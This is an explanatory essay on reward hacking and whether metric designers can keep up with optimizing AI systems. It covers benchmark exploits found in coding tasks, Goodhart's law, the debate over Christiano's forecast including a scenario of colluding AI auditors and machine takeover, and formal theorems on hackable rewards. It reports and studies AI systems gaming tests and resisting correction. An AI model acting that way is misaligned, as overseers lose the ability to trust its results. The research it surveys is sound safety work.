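# Whether the designers of metrics can keep pace with the AI systems that optimize them

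## How a metric is optimized, exploited and repaired

The *true objective* is what developers want from an AI system, such as a program that works or an answer that leaves the reader better informed. They can rarely measure it directly or in full, so they train and judge the system by a measurable stand-in, the *metric* (or proxy), for example the share of tests that the program passes. The *designer* is whoever writes, tests and repairs the metric, with whatever tools they use. The *optimizer* is whatever pushes the score up, which can be the AI system itself or the training process behind it.

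It is seldom possible to optimize an objective directly. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) traces the same problem through economics, ecology and neuroscience, and gives reasons why proxies are nearly unavoidable. Most goals can't be observed directly, nobody can foresee every consequence of every action, and anyone who has to rank options consistently ends up with a single scale.

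Much of the training at issue is *reinforcement learning*. The system attempts a task many times, a *reward function* gives each attempt a numerical score, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A programmer can write the reward function by hand. When nobody knows how to write one, as with scoring the helpfulness of an answer, developers train a *reward model* on human or AI judgements to predict what the judges would prefer. For work that a machine can check, they use a *verifier*, a program that examines the finished task and awards the score, sometimes with a model as judge.

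An *exploit* is a way to score well without achieving the true objective, and a *loophole* is the gap in the metric that allows it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give credit for length, and the optimizer will then produce longer answers that are no better. Scoring well through an exploit is called *reward hacking*. It requires no ill will or plan because, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, the reward specifies the objective only in part, so training reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly holds that a test of a finished model is spoiled when the evaluator's intent is violated, regardless of what the model understood.

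### One coding task, from test to patch

Designers usually build coding tasks from the public history of real software. They find a reported problem and the change that fixed it, then restore the code to its state before the fix. The AI system gets this code and the description of the problem. The verifier runs hidden tests on whatever the system submits. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The original fix serves as the reference solution.

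One such task comes from SWE-bench Pro V2, a public benchmark that Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5. The task involves a security option that should make a program refuse untrusted arguments. The hidden tests tried only two arguments. The model's submission refused those two and allowed all others, so it passed while providing almost no protection. In training, it would have received the same reward as a sound solution, and the model being trained would have learned to look for the tested cases.

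The designer responds with a *patch*, a change to the metric meant to close the loophole. Here the obvious patch is to add a test with an argument that the submission does not recognize. Rajan counts such a test only if the reference solution passes it and the exploit fails it, and checks both by running the code. Rajan found exploits in 23 of this benchmark's tasks and produced a working test for each.

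A patch can fail because another loophole remains. A submission can list three forbidden arguments as easily as two. SWE-bench Pro V2 had just been repaired, with its maintainers spending 404 hours of engineers' time to fix or retire 480 of 731 tasks. The 23 exploitable tasks were found after that repair, in a sample of 100, even though the attacker had only one try at each task without seeing the tests and one try with them. Another 35 tasks accepted a submission, but Rajan could not determine whether it was correct.

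A patch can also fail by rejecting honest work. If the new test expects an error message in a wording that the task never mentioned, a correct solution loses its reward. This is common when models write the tests. In an earlier experiment on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests against known exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. The faults Rajan traced were mundane, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour. Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and a newer one may well make fewer of these errors. More worryingly, in a run without any execution check, a model acting as judge counted 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

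Results are much better with the checks in place. Rajan's later pipeline produced working tests against 290 of 324 wrong solutions in one set of training data, although models, not humans, had decided which solutions were wrong. But this approach depends on a reference solution, which the designer can use to see immediately whether a new test is too strict, and no such reference exists for a helpful answer or a well-run company.

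Designers also patch parts of a verifier other than its tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer guarded its training by running the grading in a separate environment that the system could not reach. The developer also deleted later history from the code repositories, where a system could otherwise look up the fix, and had a model inspect passing submissions and cancel the reward for any it classed as a hack. Other model judges checked whether solutions had passed because of gaps in the tests, and whether the hidden tests required things that the task gave no grounds for.

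### Why strong optimization separates the score from the objective

The general principle is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 commented on how statistical regularities behave once they are used for monetary policy. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written by Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship.

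The wording is too strong, and a little algebra shows where it holds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the metric as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy between the two. Someone who picks the best of ten ordinary candidates by M will mostly get a good one. Someone who picks the best of ten million is selecting for a high G and a high ξ together, and the outcome depends on which of them has the more extreme values on offer. With normally distributed discrepancies the damage is slight. If the discrepancies follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores the metric and the goal are negatively correlated. A submission that passes every test by recognizing the tests is a freak value of this sort, nearly all ξ. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same slide as the tail thickens: further optimization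 becomes useless, and then harmful. None of this is inevitable. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case in which the metric stays informative throughout and the goal reaches its maximum.

Scarcity can also separate a metric from the true value, even without randomness. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper on a model by the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, gives an example in which the true value of a situation is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The highest possible total is about 6.64, reached when x and y are both about 3.32. If only happiness is measurable, an optimizer that maximizes x alone spends everything on it and ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If x and y both started at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25 while the metric rises throughout.

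Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result that when every feature requires resources, an optimizer that converges on the maximum of a partial metric drives each omitted feature to its lowest possible value. Neth cautions that a person who started at 2 and 2 would have ended slightly better off, because beauty could not fall below zero. Neth also notes that the theorem covers only the end point. It does not show how quickly the optimizer gets there, so we cannot tell from it whether a designer has time to add the missing features along the way.

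Weak optimization can also hide a bad metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a proxy may show no fault until the optimizer is strong enough to move beyond the typical cases, where the proxy correlated with the goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a coding system that is told to maximize test coverage (how much of a program its tests run), which can write tests that run every line but check nothing. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside the case in which a system actively manipulates its metric, on the grounds that the models of the day were too weak to do so. That reason no longer holds, since the training data Rajan examined included a solution that recognized the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prewritten table.

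### Four rates

Designers use AI too, for writing tests, reading logs and drafting patches. Whether that help grows as fast as the exploiting does is a question about rates, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has forecast that the repairs will fall behind. "Exploiting" and "repairing" are each too coarse to compare, however. Four quantities matter:

- the finding rate, at which optimizers come upon exploits;
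- the noticing rate, at which designers become aware of them;
- the closing rate, at which designers turn what they have noticed into patches that work;
- the opening rate, at which patches and new abilities create loopholes that were not there, or not within reach, before.

Flaws in a benchmark take less work to find than to fix. Rajan's attacks with Sonnet 4 exposed flaws in 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for $1.43 in model fees. The repair of SWE-bench Pro took 404 hours, or about 50 minutes of an engineer's time per task, and that average includes tasks the maintainers simply dropped. The ratio between the two figures means little, because they come from different benchmarks and the first leaves out human labour. It is still hard to doubt that fixing takes more work, since an attacker needs only a submission that passes, while a designer needs a test that rejects it and still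 accepts every honest solution.

It is easy to forget that someone has to notice an exploit, because on a scoreboard it looks like a success. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI evaluation, found it infeasible to read every record of its tests by hand, so it had language models search them for cheating, using a list of the known kinds and a category for anything else. If nobody looks in time, a model may be trained on wrong attempts that passed the tests, as Rajan's study shows. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model, trained it on 5,016 recorded attempts, all kept because the tests passed. After the training was over, Rajan checked 873 of them, and a model reviewer judged 60 to be wrong (6.9%; two reviewers between them put the share at 6.4% to 10.5%).

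The opening rate has two sources, one of which is the patch itself. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats, and when the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, it paid for tails instead. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents began farming rats. John and colleagues, who tell the story, call the general pattern a "proxy treadmill", in which every change to a metric gives those it governs something new to exploit.

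The other source is a new ability. When Rajan ran the same attack on the same 49 tasks and tests with Sonnet 5.5 in place of Sonnet 4, the share of tasks with an exploit rose from 22.4% to 57.8%. These figures are on the high side because both attackers saw the opening lines of the reference solution, and because a solution can differ from the reference and still be acceptable. Without the opening lines, Sonnet 5.5's figure was 32.0%. A stricter count, limited to differences on inputs that the task description mentions, gives 8.2% and 21.8%, a proportionally similar rise. Tools have a similar effect. NIST notes that a system able to run code has many more unintended routes to a solution, and cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible tasks.

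A designer can close more loopholes every year and still leave more of them open. The number of open loopholes changes each year by the number opened minus the number closed. Suppose a designer closes 100 in one year and 145 in the next, 45% more, while 120 open in the first year and 200 in the second. The total still rises by 20 and then by another 55. Patches can also open loopholes of their own. If each patch closes one loophole and opens r new ones on average, n patches reduce the total by only n(1 − r), so extra patching no longer helps once r reaches 1. Closing loopholes faster also doesn't help with exploits that nobody has noticed.

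Software security provides a real case of this arithmetic, although the work involved is describing flaws, not fixing them. NIST maintains the US National Vulnerability Database. Others report security flaws to the database, and NIST staff add details such as severity. According to NIST (2026), staff processed nearly 42,000 reports in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions had grown by 263% since 2020, and in the first three months of 2026 they were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST never cleared a backlog that had formed in early 2024. In April 2026 it began processing only the reports that meet its priority criteria and moved the older backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled".

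## The dispute over Christiano's forecast that repairs will fall behind

Christiano made the forecast in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how AI could go wrong without a sudden takeover by one hostile machine. The relevant half distinguishes goals whose results can be measured quickly from goals whose results can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but this method fails for someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result will show whether the attempt helped. Since machine learning also works largely by trial and error, Christiano expects it to speed up persuasion much more than understanding, and to lower reported crime more than actual crime.

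The passage on repair is only three sentences long, but it contains five claims:

1. For a while, people notice when a metric fails, improve it, and add restrictions against manipulation.
2. The system grows more complex, until repairing it exceeds what human reasoning can do directly.
3. People then hand the repairing to a process of trial and error.
4. That process also pursues something easy to measure, though perhaps over a longer period.
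5. Eventually, when people attempt a large repair, millions of optimizers with simple goals work against it.

Christiano forecasts that designers will at first notice and close loopholes about as fast as optimizers find them, and later fall behind. This is a claim about rates, but he gives no figures or date. His claim that automated repair pursues something measurable would hold at any speed, because even a repairer that works a thousand times faster needs a way to tell which repairs are good. The resistance he describes at the end is mostly about power, since even a patch that would work can't close a loophole if the systems it restrains can block it.

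The essay describes what happens if alignment fails. In the comments, Christiano wrote that his median outcome is one where people solve *intent alignment* (getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want) well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they fail, he expects repairs to prevent crude exploits, such as tampering with cameras, for a long time, because most routes to tampering pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognize and penalize.

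### Three early objections

A critic writing at the end of 2019 found this part of the essay hard to believe, and offered three reasons.

The critic's first argument was historical. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. The critic thinks people usually treat new techniques this way, applying them too widely at first and stopping when they notice where the techniques fail.

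One reply was that Dantzig's algorithm recommended menus, which he could read before anyone ate, whereas a system that acts by itself can do damage before anyone looks. Another commenter thought the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps over 90%, and history offers little precedent for that. It also matters that Dantzig never found a metric that worked. He was able to abandon the effort because he still knew how to eat without one.

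The critic's second objection was that early signs of the problem were lacking, even though companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by 2019. People replied with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms maximize clicks by pushing users towards extreme views, because extreme users are more predictable. That example is disputed. Rajan's audits show that exploits are no longer scarce, but these are exploits that somebody caught, and both the critic and Christiano would expect plenty of those at this stage.

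The third question was why ease of measurement should be singled out, when machine learning also works badly without huge datasets and is weak at working out causes. One could write a gloomy story about either. The reply was that those weaknesses will probably fade as the technology improves, while the ability to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, is the one most likely to stay missing. Tobias Baumann made a similar point in a comment on Christiano's essay. He wrote that human organizations already chase what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this bias. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, and he added that overcoming the bias would in some sense require solving alignment.

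### Why a late repair might not happen

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes five mechanisms that could keep people from noticing and fixing badly drifted metrics, as they presumably otherwise would in the end. An organization that gives up a flawed metric loses ground to competitors that keep it. People who profit from the metric lobby against changing it. People disagree about whether anything is wrong because the measured results all look good. Society forgets how to run things without the AI systems. The systems also resist changes that would lower their scores.

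Rohin Shah, a researcher who summarized the piece for his Alignment Newsletter, thought that dependence and resistance matter most. Resistance doesn't require a master plan. Clarke imagines an automated police service that must minimize the number of complaints by the end of each day. A long propaganda campaign wouldn't help it meet that goal, but the service might offer better protection to people who don't complain. Resistance becomes a bigger problem the further ahead a system plans.

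Clarke's best example of a metric going wrong involves only humans. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, but officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%, so the metric exaggerated a real improvement. The manipulation was eventually discovered. Clarke worried that machine learning systems would be harder to catch, since outsiders can at least partly see how a human institution works. Shah answered that these systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so not much is lost if AI replaces people one at a time. Clarke accepted this, but doubted that an institution made of AI systems would divide its work into the same jobs.

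These mechanisms explain why a society that has already fallen behind would stay behind. They explain much less about whether it would fall behind in the first place, and optimists focus their objections on that question.

### The case for optimism

In his overload claim, Christiano compares a growing system with human reasoning, which he treats as more or less fixed. Shah objected to this in the comments on the 2019 essay. He wrote that as AI systems become more capable, people can use them to improve human reasoning, and that doing so seems natural.

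A made-up example shows how much difference Shah's point could make. Suppose designers can cope with eight times the present complexity, and complexity doubles every year. Complexity reaches their limit after three years. A tool that quadruples their capacity once gives them two more years, while a tool that doubles their capacity every year preserves the eightfold margin indefinitely. The optimists therefore need tools that keep improving, and they have a reason to expect them, since the same progress that complicates the world also improves the tools.

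Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought the halfway state was unstable because people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI, and to undo things like feeds that manipulate users for clicks. A commenter called SoerenMind replied that a somewhat aligned system may also pursue the wrong goal when it works on alignment. The plan is most plausible if the system produces solutions that people can check.

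Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, defended that foundation in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He planned to have AI systems produce alignment research while people focused on judging it with AI assistance. This only saves effort if judging research is easier than producing it, and Leike argues that judging is easier in most fields. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Managers can't spend as long assessing a job as employees spend doing it, but companies' decisions about whom to promote and dismiss are still better than random.

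He also had evidence from an OpenAI experiment, in which people who read a model's criticisms of a text found 50% more flaws than people working alone, even though the model was not superhuman at the task and the task was not hard for humans. The experiment used a model from 2022, when models were much weaker than today's, so a current model's criticisms should help more. But current models are also better at producing flaws that are hard to see.

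Leike's figures on peer review are less convincing than they look. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write, compared with 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each). In an experiment, two committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Two committees can also agree and both be wrong because they share a blind spot, and an optimizer would search for such blind spots.

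A comment on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* proposes using each generation of models to monitor the next, so that the checker is never much weaker than the system it checks. Present models can start the process because they are fairly capable and, in the commenter's view, very aligned. If that goes well, the next generation can monitor the one after it. However, an error that one generation misses may spread to the next.

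Finally, Leike points out that everyone who develops advanced AI has an incentive to make it aligned with them, and users should likewise be willing to pay for metrics that stay reliable under optimization. The incentive is real, but his own examples show that it too depends on easy checking. Smartphones are good, and buyers can judge them. Judging nutritional supplements takes laboratory equipment, and that market is full of products with missing ingredients or contamination. Similarly, a buyer who can't tell a sound metric from an unsound one will pay for the one with the better scores. The problem is worse in Clarke's example of biased crime-prediction software, because the buyer may know about the fault and still have a reason to keep using it. A police chief who stops using the software risks a rise in reported crime, which could end his career.

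### Is checking easier than producing?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is much more pessimistic than Leike, writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that he and Christiano differ mainly over how easy it is to check solutions. His best guess is that Christiano believes it is generally easy. A commenter who knows Christiano's views objected that Christiano doesn't believe this and thinks it is hard to verify, for instance, whether someone is good at their job. Even if Christiano did believe it, the belief would be compatible with his forecast that repairs will fall behind, because checking can be easier than producing at every level of difficulty and still become too hard for people.

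Computer science supplies the clearest support for the claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. *NP* is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems have no quick method for finding a solution, and if they are right, the claim holds for a large class of problems. But *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* also argues that people who think about NP a lot get this intuition from a sample in which every problem is, by definition, easy to check.

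A machine-checked proof is the ideal case. Someone states a theorem in a formal language, and an AI system searches for a proof, which may take enormous effort and ingenuity. A proof checker confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. It doesn't matter how clever the system was, or whether it meant to deceive anyone. Leike gives a theorem-proving engine as an example of an AI system that would be useful and pretty safe.

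People still have to judge whether the theorem says what the designer wanted, because the checker only confirms the theorem as written. Suppose the designer wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The designer can fix this by also requiring that the output contain the same items as the input. This is a patch to a metric like any other, except that a designer who gets the statement right never needs to inspect the proof.

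If an AI adviser wrote a thirty-year plan for a country's schools, a reader could check its arithmetic, compare its assumptions with past data, and ask a second AI for objections. These checks would catch real mistakes, but they wouldn't show what the plan would do to people who are now five years old. Waiting would reveal some of the effects, but too late to improve the plan, and nobody could rerun the thirty years without the plan for comparison. Developers could instead train the adviser on a panel's ratings, but then the panel's approval would be the metric.

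Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives leaded petrol as a real case of this. The fuel made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have shown nothing wrong. The harm became visible only after decades of large-scale use. Wentworth's other examples concern harms that nobody thinks to check for. In one, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and the owner shares the plans without asking whether the design would make a good bomb.

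An AI critic could raise the question, but the person still has to evaluate the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the procedure lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to decide between them, however long they argue. To run an experiment, he would have to mix explosives in his own yard on the instructions of a machine he doesn't trust.

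Defenders of checking have a good answer to part of this, which is that a designer can reject any submission that is hard to judge. In one commenter's example, if it is unclear whether a pile of sand counts as tall, the designer can ask for a taller one. Leike would have developers do the same with code, throwing out any program that relies on a hunch the model can't support with evidence, even though the hunch may be right. They lose some good work but gain safety. This is fine for code, where a clearer version usually exists, but there may be no version of the school plan whose long-run effects anyone can verify.

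Leike also admits several exceptions. Assisted humans might be unable to judge a new drug with very slow side effects. If reviewers can't safely run a program because they suspect hidden traps, rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw. His usual example is the handwritten signature, which is easier to write than to authenticate. When he used it in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone in the audience objected that digital signatures are very hard to forge without the secret key, while anybody can verify them. Both kinds of signature do the same job, but somebody designed the digital kind to be easy to check, which suggests that designers can sometimes choose tasks and formats that make checking easier. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* similarly notes that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

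Another problem with the slogan is that it compares checking with doing the task properly, when in the race between exploits and repairs, checking has to be easier than faking. Checking a formal proof is easier than faking one, since the only known way to fake one is to exploit a bug in the checker. But a plausible school plan is much easier to write than a good one, and telling the two apart may be harder than writing either.

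### A world with plenty of AI auditors

In 2021 Christiano wrote a longer story in which people do use AI to evaluate AI, and do it well. Early on, an automated financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results that don't correspond to any revenue. People fix both problems by changing the rewards so that the systems responsible receive a large penalty if anyone later discovers a fraud or corrects an audit. They also audit the auditors, and install so many cameras and other sensors that corrupting one achieves nothing.

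This works for years, and life improves. But the factories now mostly make parts for other factories, and the regulations are too complicated for any human to follow. When somebody reports a danger, people can ask an AI auditor trained to be sceptical, but it always finds a problem that it can't demonstrate in terms they understand. Other auditors say all is well. People can no longer tell real warnings from false ones, and they stop listening. Machines eventually take over the sensors and the data centres while the reports remain excellent.

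Commenters asked why researchers don't have AI systems debate each other and use the results to improve alignment. Christiano replied that the AIs in the story are trained by such methods, or by better ones. Commenters also asked why an inspector AI doesn't earn a reward by exposing the plot. He answered that the plot consists of steps that don't look clearly bad to humans, even after someone has pointed out every catch. The AI inspectors extend what people can measure, but people have to validate each new sensor against measurements they already have. Real improvements come from humans recognizing good new ideas, which stays slow while everything else accelerates.

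Christiano doesn't offer this story as his main prediction. He says that in it alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he places it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thinks the scenario would be much less frightening if the changes took longer. The story does show that the 2019 forecast can come true even if AI helps a great deal with evaluation, so the prospect of such help doesn't refute the forecast.

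Wentworth describes a simpler way for repairs to backfire. In his example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some of them fix bugs, but it is easier to make the program fail silently, and over time the dashboard improves while the software gets worse. He thinks training on human approval has the same effect, since it removes the faults people see and favours the ones they overlook. Donald Hobson, a commenter on Christiano's essay, used a similar example to argue for optimism. A system told to reduce crime might begin by making the crime report forms longer, which people would quickly see through, and it would need many rounds of patching before it found a method nobody noticed. Those rounds do give people more time, but each one removes an exploit that people can see, so a growing share of the remaining exploits are hidden from them.

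### What each side should expect to see

Both sides expect repairs to work at first, so a successful repair today is weak evidence for either side. The useful evidence is whether repairs keep working as optimizers and designers both get stronger models.

If the optimists are right, designers should catch at least as large a share of exploits after everyone upgrades as they did before, and people with AI help should be able to judge work they couldn't judge alone. Models should also point out more of the flaws they can detect in their own work. Leike measured this with the *discriminator-critique gap*, the difference between how well a model can detect flaws when trained to do so and how well it points them out when asked. In 2022 the gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models grew, which Leike called worrying. If users pay for metrics that stay reliable, they should also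 abandon a metric soon after someone shows that it can be exploited, but Clarke's account implies that many will keep it as long as their competitors do.

If Christiano is right, the success of repairs should increasingly depend on the kind of task. Repairs would keep working where a machine or a quick experiment can check the result. Where the outcome takes years, scores would keep rising without independent evidence of improvement. Exploits that people found would have gone unnoticed for longer and longer, and designers would more often have to justify one automated check by citing another.

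A fall in reported exploits would not settle the dispute, because the exploits could have been either repaired or better hidden. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting flaws themselves. Leike describes deliberately making a model's answers worse and measuring how often evaluators notice, with and without AI assistance. Because the experimenters know what the flaws are, they can count how many the evaluators miss. Christiano thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory ahead of time and measure whether a remedy works, so the two sides could agree on many of the experiments. They would still disagree about flaws like the one in the fusion generator, because experimenters cannot plant a flaw they have not thought of.

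## One loophole against all of them: what can be proved

One open loophole is enough for an optimizer, so a designer has to close every loophole that matters. Suppose a metric has n such loopholes and the designer closes each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of closing them all is pⁿ. With 100 loopholes and a 99% chance of closing each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising it to 90% would require p to be about 99.9%.

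The optimizer can miss loopholes too. If it finds each remaining loophole with probability q, a given loophole causes trouble with probability (1 − p)q, and the metric holds with probability (1 − (1 − p)q)ⁿ. With q at 0.5, this is about 61%. Repeated attempts remove most of this advantage. If the optimizer gets five independent runs, with an even chance of finding a given loophole each time, it finds about 97% of the remaining loopholes, and the probability that the metric holds drops to about 38%.

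All of this assumes that loopholes are independent, that n is fixed, and that patches open no new loopholes. Real loopholes often share a cause, so a single patch may close many of them, or a designer's blind spot may leave many open. The number of loopholes also grows with the optimizer's abilities. In a model by Wang and Huang, the qualities that a metric fails to measure multiply as AI agents gain tools. At 200 loopholes, the 37% falls to 13%. Patches can also add to the total. If every second patch opens a new loophole, a designer who starts with 100 will have to close about 200.

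The calculation also assumes that the metric has loopholes. A designer might hope to write a metric that is simpler than the true objective but has none.

### When a metric is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal treatment of this hope. A *policy*, in their setting, is a rule for behaviour that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of a policy under a reward function is the total reward it earns on average, usually with a discount on later rewards. Write J₁ for the value under the true reward function and J₂ for the value under the metric. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

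J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the metric prefers π and the true objective prefers π′. A tie under either reward function doesn't count as a disagreement.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. Take three policies and two possible metrics:

| Policy | True reward | Metric that pays for the attic | Metric that pays for the attic and bedroom |
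|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic metric is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The metric that rewards two rooms ties those policies but never reverses the true order, so it is unhackable here, and it stays unhackable if we add the other five combinations of rooms. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything the metric leaves out is worth no more in total than the least valuable thing it includes. Rounding can also be safe. A metric that rewards every room equally works if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3, the metric wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

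This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans each of the other rooms with probability ¼, earns on average 1.5 points of true reward and 1.25 points under the two-room metric. Under that metric, this policy scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1.25 against 1), although it earns less true reward (1.5 against 2).

This always happens when the set of policies contains an *open set*, according to the paper's Theorem 1. Roughly, this means that one can start from some policy in the set, shift its action probabilities slightly in any direction, and still be inside the set. A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy in the set the same value. If the metric and the true reward function are both non-trivial on such a set and the pair is unhackable, they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in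 the same order.

The proof works because value is linear. A policy's value is the sum, over every action in every situation, of how often the policy takes that action there (its *visit count*) times the reward. Policies of equal value therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. If the metric's surfaces tilt differently from the true objective's, some small step always raises one value and lowers the other, and in an open set that step leads to another permitted policy. This can be avoided only if the surfaces coincide and both values increase in the same direction.

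The theorem still applies if we assume that training won't settle on bad policies and consider only good ones, because the set of policies that score close to the maximum also contains an open set. The same is true of the set of policies that are almost deterministic. A patch to a metric can remove a thousand disagreements with the true objective, but if one remains, the pair is still hackable.

How far the theorem applies in practice is less clear. A neural network with fewer parameters than the task has situations can't adjust each probability separately, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set. For infinite sets of policies that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues have no general result, only one example that allows an unhackable metric and one that doesn't.

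### Finite menus, and a correction

The result is more favorable if the system must choose from a finite list of policies. In the original version of Theorem 2, every true reward function has a non-trivial metric that is unhackable but not equivalent to it, provided that at least two policies in the finite set have different visit counts. One can find this metric by gradually changing the true reward function into its opposite. Eventually some pair of policies becomes tied, just before their order would reverse. Stopping there gives a metric that treats those two policies as equally good and doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

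*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Two policies are enough to show why, since any two points lie on a line. Suppose the true objective ranks policy A above policy B. A metric that ranks A higher is equivalent to the objective, one that ranks B higher makes the pair hackable, and one that ties them is trivial. This leaves no metric of the kind the theorem guarantees. Whenever the points lie on a line, every pair of policies becomes tied at the same moment, so there is no point at which only some pairs are tied. The paper describes the missing condition as a minor oversight, and designers will rarely run into this case.

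The corrected theorem is still of limited use to a designer. Its construction starts from the true reward function, which the designer lacks. A finite set of policies can also be enormous. In a world of 36 squares with four possible moves from each, there are 4³⁶, or about 5 × 10²¹, deterministic policies that depend only on the current position.

The same paper proves its own impossibility result about *world models*, which predict what a system's actions will lead to. A world model is exploitable if one policy can look better than another in the model but be worse in reality, which can happen even when the reward function is perfect. On any set of policies containing an open set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as they rank in reality or gives them all the same value. Value is not linear in a world model's probabilities, so the argument about flat surfaces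 fails. The new proof uses small changes to a policy instead. Either some change raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality, or the two values always rise together, in which case the rankings agree everywhere. This argument also covers reward functions and gives Skalse's Theorem 1 as a special case. Designers who test their patches in simulation can therefore be misled even by a faultless metric if the simulator is slightly wrong.

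For world models, a finite set of policies gives no guarantee like Theorem 2's. The paper's counterexample is mild, though. Every possible world model ranks the example's three policies in the same order, so no model is imperfect but safe, and there is nothing to exploit either.

### How likely, and how harmful

These theorems show that a disagreement exists, but not that an optimizer will find it, so they leave q in the opening calculation undetermined. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it treats both directions of disagreement alike. A robot that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would score badly on dishes and very well on the true objective. That would make the pair hackable, but it would be no cause for concern. They do see a danger if such behaviour is simple, because it may appear early in training, when the true reward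 is still high, and lead people to trust a metric that fails later.

Experiments give some idea of how often optimizers find the bad cases. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, whose work Skalse and colleagues cite, wrote flawed reward functions by hand and trained systems on them. Reward hacking appeared in five of nine settings. Because they chose the flaws themselves, this isn't a rate for metrics in general, but it shows that optimizing a flawed metric doesn't always lead to reward hacking.

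The theorems don't measure harm either, since a reversal worth a millionth of a point counts as much as a disaster. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a graded version, in which a disagreement counts only if each side prefers its own choice by more than ε. Suppose the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the world model's probabilities for any single step. Then no such disagreement is possible as long as the effective planning horizon, in steps, is at most

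H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If ε is 1, the maximum reward for a single step, and δ is 0.01, planning is safe in this sense up to 11 steps ahead. For 101 steps, δ has to fall to 0.0001. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

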